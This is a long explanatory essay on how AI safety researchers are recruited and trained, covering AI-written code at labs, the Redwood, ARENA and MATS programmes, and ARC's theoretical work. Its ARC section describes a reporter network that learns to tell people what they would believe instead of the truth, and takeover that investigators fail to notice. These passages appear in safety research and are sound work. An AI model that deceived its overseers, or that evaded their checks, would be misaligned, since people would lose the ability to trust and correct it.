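In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said he had not written any code himself for more than two months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported similar statements from both companies. By May, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. TechSpot reported that Google's figure was 75%, up from 25% in October 2024.

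These percentages don't show how much faster engineers work. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert them into a speedup, and that they depend on whether one counts code such as single-use scripts. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company suspected was also too high.

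Even so, the change undermines the pull-request test, because a successful pull request no longer shows that the person who submitted it is a good engineer. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, along with the project's code. The model must write a fix that passes the project's own tests, which is close to what Jones had asked engineers to imagine doing. Within two years, models went from solving a few per cent of these problems to solving nearly all of them.

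Anthropic's own hiring test had the same problem. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 did better than most human applicants, so Hume made the test harder and cut the time limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then equalled the best result any person had achieved in that time. He tried a task based on one of his trickier pieces of real work, and Claude solved that too. Finally he used puzzles with a tiny, very strange instruction set, unlike anything Claude was likely to have seen. He was sad to give up a test that resembled the job.

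Hume still wanted to hire strong engineers. He wrote that they now spent their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that systems worked correctly, and simplifying Claude's code. The MATS interviews of late 2025 suggest that junior engineers are worse at this, because they tend to accept an agent's bad designs. DeepMind's safety team lets applicants use agents in all its engineering interviews, and expects most applicants who don't use them to fail.

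Demand for engineers at DeepMind had even grown. In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin that the safety team already had plenty of ideas and that the harder part was putting them into practice. A new version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change that makes it safer may unexpectedly make it worse at something else. The team therefore had more need than before for people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", and less for people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Shah added that research taste and conceptual ability still mattered. An agent can write the code for a safety feature quickly, but the feature may still make something else in the product worse.

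Jones's argument therefore needs some changes. Experiments on large models still depend on a lot of software, but AI can now write most of it, so people who can do so are less scarce. Engineers who can tell whether a large system is working properly are still hard to find. Some of Anthropic's staff felt the loss. One employee, quoted anonymously by Anthropic, said that on days when everything went well they couldn't help thinking "nothing I do matters".

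Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, suggests which human skills still matter. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a confirmed success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Knowledge of the task mattered more. Novices reached a confirmed success in 15% of all their sessions, and people with at least an intermediate understanding did so in 28 to 33%. Claude judged the users' expertise and the results, and few of these people were building frontier models. Still, the study suggests that a researcher who knows exactly what an experiment should test may now need less help from an engineer.

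This could restore some of the advantage that researchers had before 2021. In mid-2026 Anthropic said that people were still better than Claude at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. In the work on supervising a stronger model, two researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results.

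AI models may eventually develop research taste, however. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these figures don't show that the models had better judgement overall than the researchers, but they do show that the models were improving.

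## Training programmes and who entered through them

In November 2021, the month of Jones's appeal, a new safety laboratory in Berkeley called Redwood Research offered a three-week course in machine-learning engineering to people who wanted to work on alignment. It planned to take about 20 people, and about 500 applied. Two later programmes, ARENA and MATS, have trained far more people and have published figures on whom they chose.

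### Redwood's bootcamp

Redwood Research's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021) invited "technically talented effective altruists" to apply. Redwood wanted a mixture of students, young professionals and people who already worked on alignment but needed to brush up on machine learning. Buck Shlegeris, who had earlier screened programmers for MIRI, designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. Engineers from alignment organisations taught it, and participants did much of the work in pairs. The organisers paid everyone's expenses.

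Redwood raised the number of places to 30 and told the people it rejected that many of them seemed very capable. The response suggests that many people had been waiting for a way into the field. It is weaker evidence of how many could have done the work, since applying was easy and the course was free. Some applicants set up a chat server where people could study Redwood's outline independently.

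The Singularity Institute had wanted people with the ability of an Olympiad medallist, which is a fixed standard. Redwood had places for only about one in 17 applicants, so they had to be better than most of the others who applied. A competent programmer who cared about the problem no longer had to be a mathematical prodigy, but could still be turned away because there weren't enough teachers.

Twenty-eight people took part in Redwood Research's first ML for Alignment Bootcamp in January 2022. *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* advertised about 40 places for a second round that August and reported that several of the first participants were already working full-time on alignment. Replying to a reader under the advertisement, Redwood said the course, which taught people to program neural networks, could also be valuable to theoretical researchers. Two years earlier,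 by contrast, a programmer had impressed MIRI by working through exercises in formal proof.

### ARENA

In an early call for applicants, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) compared itself to Redwood's bootcamp, but it was longer, at six weeks, and gave more time for projects. It now lasts four or five weeks and runs in a London office that it shares with other safety groups. ARENA (2025) says its mission is to give people the engineering skills, community and confidence to contribute to technical AI safety.

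ARENA published a detailed account of its eighth round, held in May and June 2026. Participants worked mostly in pairs, after a lecture each morning:

1. In an optional first week they revised the basics of neural networks and of PyTorch.
2. They then built a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and studied what happens inside one. In a standard exercise, a small model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary". The task is to find out which parts of the network notice that John's name has come up twice and which parts supply the other name.
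3. In the week on reinforcement learning they wrote several of the main algorithms and applied human feedback to language models, a descendant of the method that taught a simulated robot to do backflips in 2017.
4. They wrote tests for dangerous abilities in language models and built AI agents to take them.
5. They spent the last week on a project of their own and on looking for jobs.

ARENA participants rated their confidence in building a standard reinforcement-learning agent at 2.9 out of 10 before the course and 7.6 after it. On average, they estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. The course had no comparison group, so these figures mainly show that participants felt they had learned a lot. One participant thought the speed mattered less than the structure and motivation the course provided, without which they might not have done the work at all.

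Applicants to ARENA took a coding test and then an interview. The programme looked for programming skill, especially in Python, and for people likely to go into safety rather than AI development in general. It received 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous round. It chose 35 people (the summary of its account gives 30), of whom 27 started and 26 finished. Participants rated their skill with PyTorch at 4.3 out of 10 on arrival, so most of them probably could not have passed Jones's pull-request test.

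ARENA was designed to produce engineers, and its earlier rounds drew heavily on mid-career software engineers. In this round, only one of the 26 participants was working as a software engineer when they joined, and four had more than a year of professional software engineering experience. Twelve had a doctorate or were studying for one, in subjects including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Eight were already working in AI safety or had come from another safety fellowship.

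Six ARENA participants had full-time safety jobs when the course ended, but all six had secured them before it began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them as a direct result of attending. At least in the short run, ARENA more often admitted people who were already on their way into the field than brought new people into it. Some earlier alumni joined safety organisations such as Apollo Research, and others did further training at MATS.

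### MATS

The mentoring programme MATS began in late 2021. According to MATS (2026), fellows spend twelve weeks on a research project, usually in Berkeley or London. They write a research plan, present a poster at the end, and can then apply for another six to twelve months of funding. About three-quarters stay on. The programme pays for housing and computing, and will add a $19,200 stipend in the coming winter round.

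How fellows work at MATS depends on their mentor. According to the MATS page for people who do experiments, Anthropic's researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and each project then has a main mentor who makes the important decisions. Fellows meet their mentors weekly and may talk to each other daily. They can also pitch their own ideas to Anthropic's mentors. But some mentors at Google DeepMind tell fellows not to expect to work on their own ideas, so newcomers in those groups learn to carry out research before they choose their own projects.

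MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. A first screening removed about 10%, and scoring reduced the rest to 804. Mentors ranked 189 whom they would take, and 126 received offers, about one in 17 applicants.

For empirical research, a language model graded each applicant's materials and combined the grades with this formula:

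score = 0.50·m·R + 0.35·(0.50·L + 0.30·W + 0.20·M) + 0.15·S

R stands for research skill, L for machine-learning engineering, W for software engineering, M for mathematics and S for soft skills such as communication. The multiplier m is 1 if the applicant's research experience closely matches the projects they want to join, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it is in a distant one.

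Multiplying out the brackets gives the two kinds of engineering 28% of the weight and mathematics 7%. If each grade is out of 100, a researcher with 90 in a distant field gets 27 points for research, while one with 70 in a closely related field gets 35. A perfect grade in mathematics adds only 7 points, so it would not close that gap of 8 even if the other researcher got zero in mathematics. In 2012 Muehlhauser had put mathematical ability first because he thought it was the hardest thing to teach.

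The formula only decided which applicants reached the mentors, who had their own preferences. According to an overview of the same analysis (MATS, 2026), interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skill. Mentors in control, who study how to use AI safely even if it might be working against its users, preferred software engineering and soft skills.

The overview also examines coding test scores from three earlier rounds. When each admitted applicant was paired with each rejected one, the admitted applicant had the higher score in 70 to 78% of pairs. But among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to how highly mentors later rated their work. Most people who did badly on the test had been rejected, so nobody could observe how they would have done, and the finding doesn't show that programming is useless in safety research. It does suggest that, above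 some level, being better at coding didn't go with being better at research.

MATS now tests research taste as well as technical skill. In the 90-minute 2026 version that one applicant described, candidates read about a fictional situation involving AI, suggested explanations and decided which to investigate first. Soares had judged whether recruits shared MIRI's research taste by whether they found its problems exciting, and MATS is trying to measure something similar.

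Like MIRI before it, MATS considers applicants' outlook as well as their ability. It asks them to rank several dangers from AI and compares their answers with its own ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors wanted 15% of the fifth of applicants whose answers were closest to that ranking, and 4% of the fifth whose answers were furthest from it. The closest matches may also have been stronger candidates in other ways.

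### What happened to MATS alumni

In spring 2026, MATS (2026) counted 527 alumni. It reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security, though this may include many people without a conventional job. Of the fellows who received extra funding after one 2024 round, 61% were working full-time on safety within five months: 33% were doing independent research, 22% were taking a doctorate and only 6% had joined a technical safety organisation. Another 17% had not found employment.

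These figures also don't show what would have happened without MATS, which chooses people who are already committed and talented. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about what had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. Still, nearly as many named the résumé as the skills, which suggests that a place at MATS has become a credential in a field that no longer requires a doctorate.

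### Whom employers wanted

In early 2024 yams and colleagues interviewed senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others for between half an hour and two hours each, to find out whom MATS should train. Besides Connectors, who build conceptual models, and Iterators, who run experiments quickly, they described Amplifiers, who understand the research well enough to contribute but are best at managing people and projects. They summarised the demand from four kinds of employer or funder:

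| Where the researcher would work | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors appear only once, in second place. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced Connector with a record of good ideas. One interviewee, asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good because many people in the field had poor ones. Universities wanted research that linked today's models to older ideas about AI, so they valued Connectors more than companies did.

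The large AI companies needed people to run their long lists of experiments. Several interviewees wanted about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Yams explained this in the comments by recalling a line about a time when "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work", which former physicists in the field attribute to Paul Dirac. The Singularity Institute's recruiters had thought that only first-rate people were good enough.

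Two readers questioned the ranking. One said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they needed was like asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. The interviews left out organisations that didn't exist yet, and Connectors would have founded many of them. The other reader, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic, thought that yams and colleagues had undervalued research engineers. They wrote that one of their team's recent papers would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without engineers, but also that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager.

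The categories also affected whom MATS admitted. Yams and colleagues thought Iterators were easy to recognise, because if two people get the same score on a coding test, the one who finished sooner is the better Iterator. Several experts might have to talk to someone for weeks to recognise a good Connector. MATS decided to favour Iterators, partly because they were easier to identify and train, and expected some of them to become Connectors with experience.

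John Teichman, who carried out the late-2025 interviews for MATS, found that the main shortage was now of senior people who could supervise others. Organisations that can't spare anyone to train a beginner hire people who need little supervision. They trust a colleague who has worked with a candidate more than a degree or even a publication. One interviewee complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. Three months at MATS gives a mentor time to form an opinion of a candidate, though some employers thought that too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision.

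Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to run experiments. Teichman added in the comments that the large companies were starting to look for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste". His account summarises impressions, and nobody has systematically checked how well the 2024 interviews predicted later hiring.

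### Counting theorists and experimenters

Theoretical work accounts for about 2% of the active technical posts in the 2025 list of safety organisations. Eight of these posts are in agent foundations, and the other four are in other theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center. The list has 122 posts in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 82 in the safety of language models. A further 210 are in a miscellaneous category, which the list's author describes as mostly empirical.

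Each organisation has a single category, so the count can easily miss borderline work. All 40 posts at Anthropic count as interpretability, and a theorist at Google DeepMind would be counted as miscellaneous. The list also includes one organisation twice, with 10 posts in one entry and 40 in the other. The true share of theorists could easily be two or three times as high and still be small.

Published papers give a similar result. Another project had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model classified 2,328 as AI safety and put each in one of 17 areas. Interpretability had 657 papers and agent foundations had 27, just over 1% of the safety papers. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so safety was also gaining acceptance in mainstream machine learning.

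There was no general category for theory, so a theorem about the inside of a neural network would probably have counted as interpretability. Conferences also miss work that appears only on forums or in reports, including much agent foundations research. They miss some empirical work too. Only nine of the papers were about control, although Redwood and several mentors at Google DeepMind specialise in it.

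Funding is harder to divide between theory and engineering. Among the same safety papers, 120 acknowledged money from Open Philanthropy and 10 from the next largest charitable funder, but these counts don't show how much money went to theory. Funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas, which would discourage a theorist who wants to start from scratch. Yams and colleagues themselves believed there were few openings for theory that was not about current kinds of AI.

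Newcomers were more interested in theory than one would guess from these numbers. Applicants to the summer 2026 round of MATS could choose more than one track, and 687 of them (31%) chose theory, while 1,683 chose empirical research. Of the 126 who received offers, 107 had chosen empirical research and 36 theory, but the 36 include people who chose both and joined an empirical project. Choosing theory also took little effort, since it meant ticking a box and perhaps answering another question.

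On the page for its theory track, MATS still argues that experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems and asks for "deep mathematical maturity". At least one mentor, for a project on estimating quantities without random sampling, asks for the mathematics of a strong undergraduate, which is modest by the standards of 2012. But MATS has dropped "Theory" from its name, which changed from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars to Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. The change may have had more to do with adding policy and security than with any loss of respect for theory.

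### Whether entry widened

Training programmes have many more places than they used to. Redwood trained 28 people in its first round. MATS had 63 in the winter of 2023–24 and made twice as many offers in summer 2026. Applicants also need fewer formal qualifications. MATS gives little weight to education or seniority in its empirical track, and MATS (2026) welcomes technical researchers who have never worked on machine learning. ARENA's syllabus is open, so people can study it without winning a place. OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2* offered a two-week version in Oxford.

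The odds of admission have barely changed, though. Redwood took about 6% of its applicants in 2021, MATS made offers to 6% in summer 2026, and 5% of ARENA's applicants started its course. The same people may apply to several programmes, so the total number of people applying is unknown. The programmes have also begun to form a sequence. MATS recommends ARENA to applicants as preparation, and some of ARENA's places go to people who have already completed another fellowship. Someone may therefore have to get into two or three selective programmes before applying for a job.

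Applicants do not need a doctorate, but more of them have one. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that people with doctorates made up 20% of applicants in the sixth round and 28% in the ninth. People with experience in other professions are also trying to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 of them who were making serious efforts to get in, after people in the field had been saying for at least a year that they were needed.

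*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) urges people to apply even if they feel unqualified. The applicant got into OpenAI's group with no machine learning on their résumé and a poor score on the coding test. But they had finished a degree in mathematics and computer science in three years, written three research papers, and won a software internship at a well-known company. Eight of the nine groups they applied to rejected them, as did two other fellowships. They spent 35 to 40 hours on the process, and gave up a place on a master's course to accept.

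A few candidates are in great demand. One 2024 applicant, who wrote *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, interviewed with twelve mentors and received offers from five, then took a different opportunity.

Women are still a minority in these programmes. Among summer 2026 applicants to MATS who gave their gender, 31% were women, up from 24% three rounds earlier. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* found that mentors approved 7.0% of the women and 8.3% of the men, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the imbalance therefore arises before anyone applies. At ARENA, seven of the 26 who finished in 2026 were women, down from ten of 29 in the round before.

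Entry also depends on where people live and whom they know. ARENA requires people to come to London, and MATS accepts remote fellows only in exceptional cases. Both pay for travel and housing, which helps with the cost but not with a job or children at home. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time alternative for people who can't leave their work or families for months. ARENA deliberately advertises through channels that people interested in AI safety already follow. At MATS, references from people at safety organisations were more closely associated with selection than other kinds of reference, and outsiders are the least likely to have them.

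Ryan Kidd, a former physicist who co-directs MATS, does not think safety research requires a doctorate. He recalled someone saying that a physics doctorate and three years of running a successful effective altruism group did not qualify a person for it. Kidd hoped the field could be broader than that, but he called its programmes and job market "highly elite", which he blamed on a shortage of strong founders, grantmakers and people who build up the field. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he said the easiest way to help the field grow was to find more Amplifiers.

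## The Alignment Research Center and theory about neural networks, 2021–2026

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in 2021, after leading alignment research at OpenAI. He had already done both theory and experiments, co-writing the paper on programs that cooperate and, at OpenAI, helping to train a simulated robot to do backflips using people's judgements. At ARC he returned to theory. ARC works on prosaic alignment, largely with pen and paper, and studies trained neural networks, whereas MIRI had mostly studied idealised agents.

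In *ARC is hiring!*, a job notice from early 2022, ARC said it wanted methods that would keep working "regardless of how far we scaled up ML" (machine learning). Nobody can test that on today's models, so ARC's researchers looked for any conceivable situation in which a method would fail, and dropped the method if they found one.

This approach appealed to Holden Karnofsky, even though he had told MIRI in 2013 that he would rather wait for an AI to experiment on. By 2022 he was on ARC's board. In *Consider trying the ELK contest*, Karnofsky (2022) still called experiments one of the best ways to learn how hard alignment would be, but worried that some problems would be hard to notice that way. He also thought theorists could easily spend years on "fake progress", but at ARC an idea could fail within a day.

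### The diamond in the vault

ARC's founding problem was eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK: how to train a model to report what it has worked out, even when nobody can check the answer. The knowledge is latent because it is somewhere in the network's internal numbers and may never appear in its output. ARC's main example is a vault that protects a diamond:

1. A neural network called the predictor learns to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the locks, traps and other machinery.
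2. People judge which predicted videos look good, and software searches for actions that lead to such videos.
3. Some of the plans it finds are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.
4. The predictor could hardly predict that video without having worked out, in some sense, that the picture would be a fake. So the designers train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

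The designers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters do equally well on those cases. ARC calls one the direct translator, because it translates what the predictor has computed into plain language. The other is the human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
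|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

More examples like the first two rows can't separate the two reporters. Examples like the third would lead training to reward the human simulator, because people would mark the wrong answer as correct. Training may also favour the simulator because the predictor might understand the world in a way so unlike ours that translating it takes far more computation than imitating a person.

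A solution would be useful well beyond vaults. Karnofsky pointed out that people could ask such an AI whether they had missed anything that would change their minds. He admitted that it is unclear how often real training produces human simulators, but ARC was looking for a method that would work even if training always produced them.

### The prize contest

In January 2022 ARC invited anyone to send in a solution. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal would earn $5,000 if it survived all the counterexamples ARC had already described, even if it did not solve the problem. A proposal that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

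Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then repeats this, halving the time with each attempt. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames, and the camera misses it. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

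ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's internal state but greatly changes the world it describes. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly, so the penalty would fall on it rather than on a dishonest reporter.

ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No entry won a $50,000 prize. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, had received 40 entries in its first round and only 10 in its fourth, which its organisers partly blamed on a lack of prestige. ELK offered much more money and came from a researcher whom many entrants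 admired, so it is hard to tell whether the money or the researcher's reputation attracted them.

Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people to hire. ARC worried that good candidates were "selecting themselves out" because they overestimated how much experience they needed, and it encouraged people to ask "dumb" questions. The worry was justified in at least one case. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience commented under Karnofsky's post that they had come up with two strategies after two hours of reading. The engineer assumed this meant they had misunderstood the problem, and didn't want to waste ARC's time with a submission. ARC asked to see the strategies anyway.

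In the same discussion, an ARC staff member suggested as a rule of thumb that someone with an undergraduate degree in mathematics or computer science, but no background in alignment, might be a "pretty good fit" for the field if they had a decent proposal after about 30 hours. This standard was far more generous than the Singularity Institute's in 2012, and people could apply it to themselves at home. Karnofsky, who had almost no formal technical education, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if his seat on the board had not made him ineligible. But he had also talked with Christiano about AI for years and had commented on a draft of the report.

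The results give the winners' names but not their backgrounds, so they don't show how many were new to the field. Several clearly weren't, including James Payor and Abram Demski, who had both worked for MIRI. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By 2023 he was one of ARC's three permanent theorists, and he is now its vice president of research. His case shows that the contest was a good way to recruit, but not that ARC was hiring people without credentials, since he had been a researcher at OpenAI.

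The contest also brought people into empirical work. One entrant persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley so they could work on ELK together. The friend stayed, learned technical skills and became a research resident at Anthropic. The entrant later criticised ARC's habit of rejecting a method because of a single imaginable failure, and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they were likely to reduce the danger. Experimenters took up ARC's question too. EleutherAI, a group known for its open-source language models, started a project called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and credited Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem.

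### Estimates that presume independence

ARC next tried to explain a network's behaviour well enough to detect when the network produces a normal output for an abnormal reason. In the vault example, the predictor usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. If it predicts the same picture for some other reason, the method should flag the prediction.

A mathematical proof would be the most reliable explanation, but a network with billions of internal numbers is too complicated for anyone to prove much about what it does. Interpretability researchers describe parts of networks in terms that people can follow, but many of their central concepts have no exact definition. ARC wanted a kind of explanation between these two, which it called a heuristic argument. A computer could check each step, as with a proof, but the conclusion would be an estimate that new information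 might change.

The simplest heuristic argument assumes that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. For example, 25 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 4, and 16 are multiples of 6. If the two properties were independent, about 100 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 4 of the numbers would be divisible by both.

The correct answer is 8. The estimate is too low because it ignores the fact that multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even. Among the 50 even numbers, half are multiples of 4 and 32% are multiples of 6. Presuming independence only among the even numbers gives 50 × 0.5 × 0.32 = 8. The first estimate was a reasonable guess, and noticing the connection improved it. ARC wanted general rules for making and revising such estimates, and began to set them out in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*.

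The same reasoning applies to a neural network. A typical artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights of 3 and 4, and each input is an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Someone who ran the neuron on 100 random pairs of inputs and averaged the outputs would typically be wrong by about 0.3.

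The calculation gets harder in the next layer because neurons that share inputs no longer have independent outputs. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, passes an approximate description of the averages, spreads and correlations from each layer to the next, without ever running the network on a particular input.

This could matter for safety because running a model many times reveals little about very rare disasters. A physicist who visited ARC for two weeks gave an example in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Tests might show that a model does something terrible at most once in a million uses, which is not good enough for a system that billions of people use for years. Nobody could run the 10³⁰ tests needed to show that the chance is below 10⁻³⁰. But if a disaster requires three independent conditions, and an analysis of the network shows that each has a probability below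 10⁻¹⁰, then the chance of all three is below 10⁻³⁰.

This calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If one hidden cause always produced all three together, the chance could be as high as 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ times greater. A model's search for an opportunity to misbehave might be such a cause. ARC's methods would have to find such connections inside the network, as inspection did in the example with even numbers.

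### Results and remaining problems

In 2025 ARC set itself the goal of estimating a network's behavior at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Neyman (2025), in *ARC progress update*, called that year's theoretical progress the fastest since he first worked there as an intern in 2022. He credited most of it to the new goal, which was more concrete than ARC's earlier ones.

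ARC reported in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that its estimates were significantly better than sampling for one class of simple networks, those with many neurons in each layer and random weights. The basic algorithm dated from 2022, but ARC wrote that it found the details that made the algorithm accurate enough only because it had started trying to beat sampling.

In 2026 ARC opened the problem to the public with AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests. Entrants receive a network's random weights and a fixed computing budget, and must predict the average output of each neuron (AIcrowd, *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*). The first phase had $50,000 in prizes. Software ranks the entries by accuracy, so an unknown entrant can do well without having to persuade a judge. In the earlier ELK contest, entrants had to persuade judges that their ideas were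 promising, and ARC admitted that its standards had shifted slightly halfway through.

Unlike random networks, however, dangerous networks will have been trained. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) acknowledged that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He said that explaining the tiny networks in AlgZoo, ARC's collection, would be a huge milestone. One of them has 432 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions.

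A reader objected that a complete explanation of a model still wouldn't show whether it was doing what people wanted. Whether an employee has followed a manager's wishes depends on what the manager meant, what the manager didn't know and who else was affected, and none of that is in the employee's brain. Christiano had told another reader that ARC's method would never output a statement such as "the model is trying to take over". Instead, people would ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and that probability would rise sharply when a takeover began. He conceded that this fails if the AI takes over in a way that investigators wouldn't notice. The fake picture in the vault raises the same difficulty, so ARC still has to solve part of its original problem.

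### Whom ARC wanted to hire

ARC looked for mathematical ability from the start. Christiano and Xu (2021), then its only two researchers, described an ideal candidate who had designed algorithms, proved theorems and understood the alignment problem well. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* explained that by 2023 ARC needed people trained in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science even more. But it no longer minded whether they had worked on alignment, because its research had reached concrete mathematical problems. Yudkowsky had similarly valued the Löbian obstacle because mathematicians could work on it without first sharing his view of AI.

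ARC had only three permanent theorists in 2023. Applicants that year took a three-hour test of mathematical and programming puzzles and then spent a day at the office. Most salaries were between $150,000 and $400,000. ARC welcomed people with no research record but expected to make them visiting researchers for one to three months first. Only people with an easily judged track record were likely to get a permanent job straight away.

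The requirements had changed little by December 2026. The Alignment Research Center said that most successful candidates had a strong theoretical background, and that experience of empirical machine learning was a plus but not necessary. Most of its staff had started as visitors, usually for about ten weeks. For its projects at MATS, it asked for a strong mathematics background and "mathematical maturity". Engineers could enter much of the field without a doctorate or a talent for proofs, but ARC had, if anything, become more like MIRI when it held workshops for mathematicians.

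Personal contacts also helped. The physicist who wrote about visiting ARC got the invitation over pizza from another physicist who had a position there. The visitor had thought of ARC as unusually abstract and was surprised to spend the days at a whiteboard arguing about "astonishingly concrete" problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting.

### Standing and money for theory

ARC's founder, Christiano, had more standing than its output of about four posts in 2025 would suggest. He was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute before returning to run ARC in 2026. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he would serve on its safety committee. Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

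These honours are better evidence of Christiano's prestige than of theory's. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as the inventor of training from human feedback, which is empirical work and much better known than heuristic arguments. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported on the lectures, which were about AI systems that resist human control. OpenAI and Hinton may simply have wanted his judgement about risk. Still, his years on abstract problems evidently did not harm his reputation.

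While recruiting, Christiano wrote that the safety community undervalues work like ARC's, though he didn't blame people for preferring other projects. He put the chance that existing methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman at only 20 to 30%, and described ARC's research as a backup plan. He guessed that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and believed very few other projects could reduce it as much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, had criticised ARC's mathematics in 2023.

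Public money has also reached theorists. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, gave £27 million to 60 research teams in the first round of its Alignment Project, an average of £450,000 each. Griffin (2026) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the project had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and that a second round was due that summer. The winning projects included economics and cognitive science as well as mathematics and learning theory, which studies what a system can learn from a given amount of data, so theory received only part of the money. Even a tenth of the total would pay for several groups the size of ARC in 2025.

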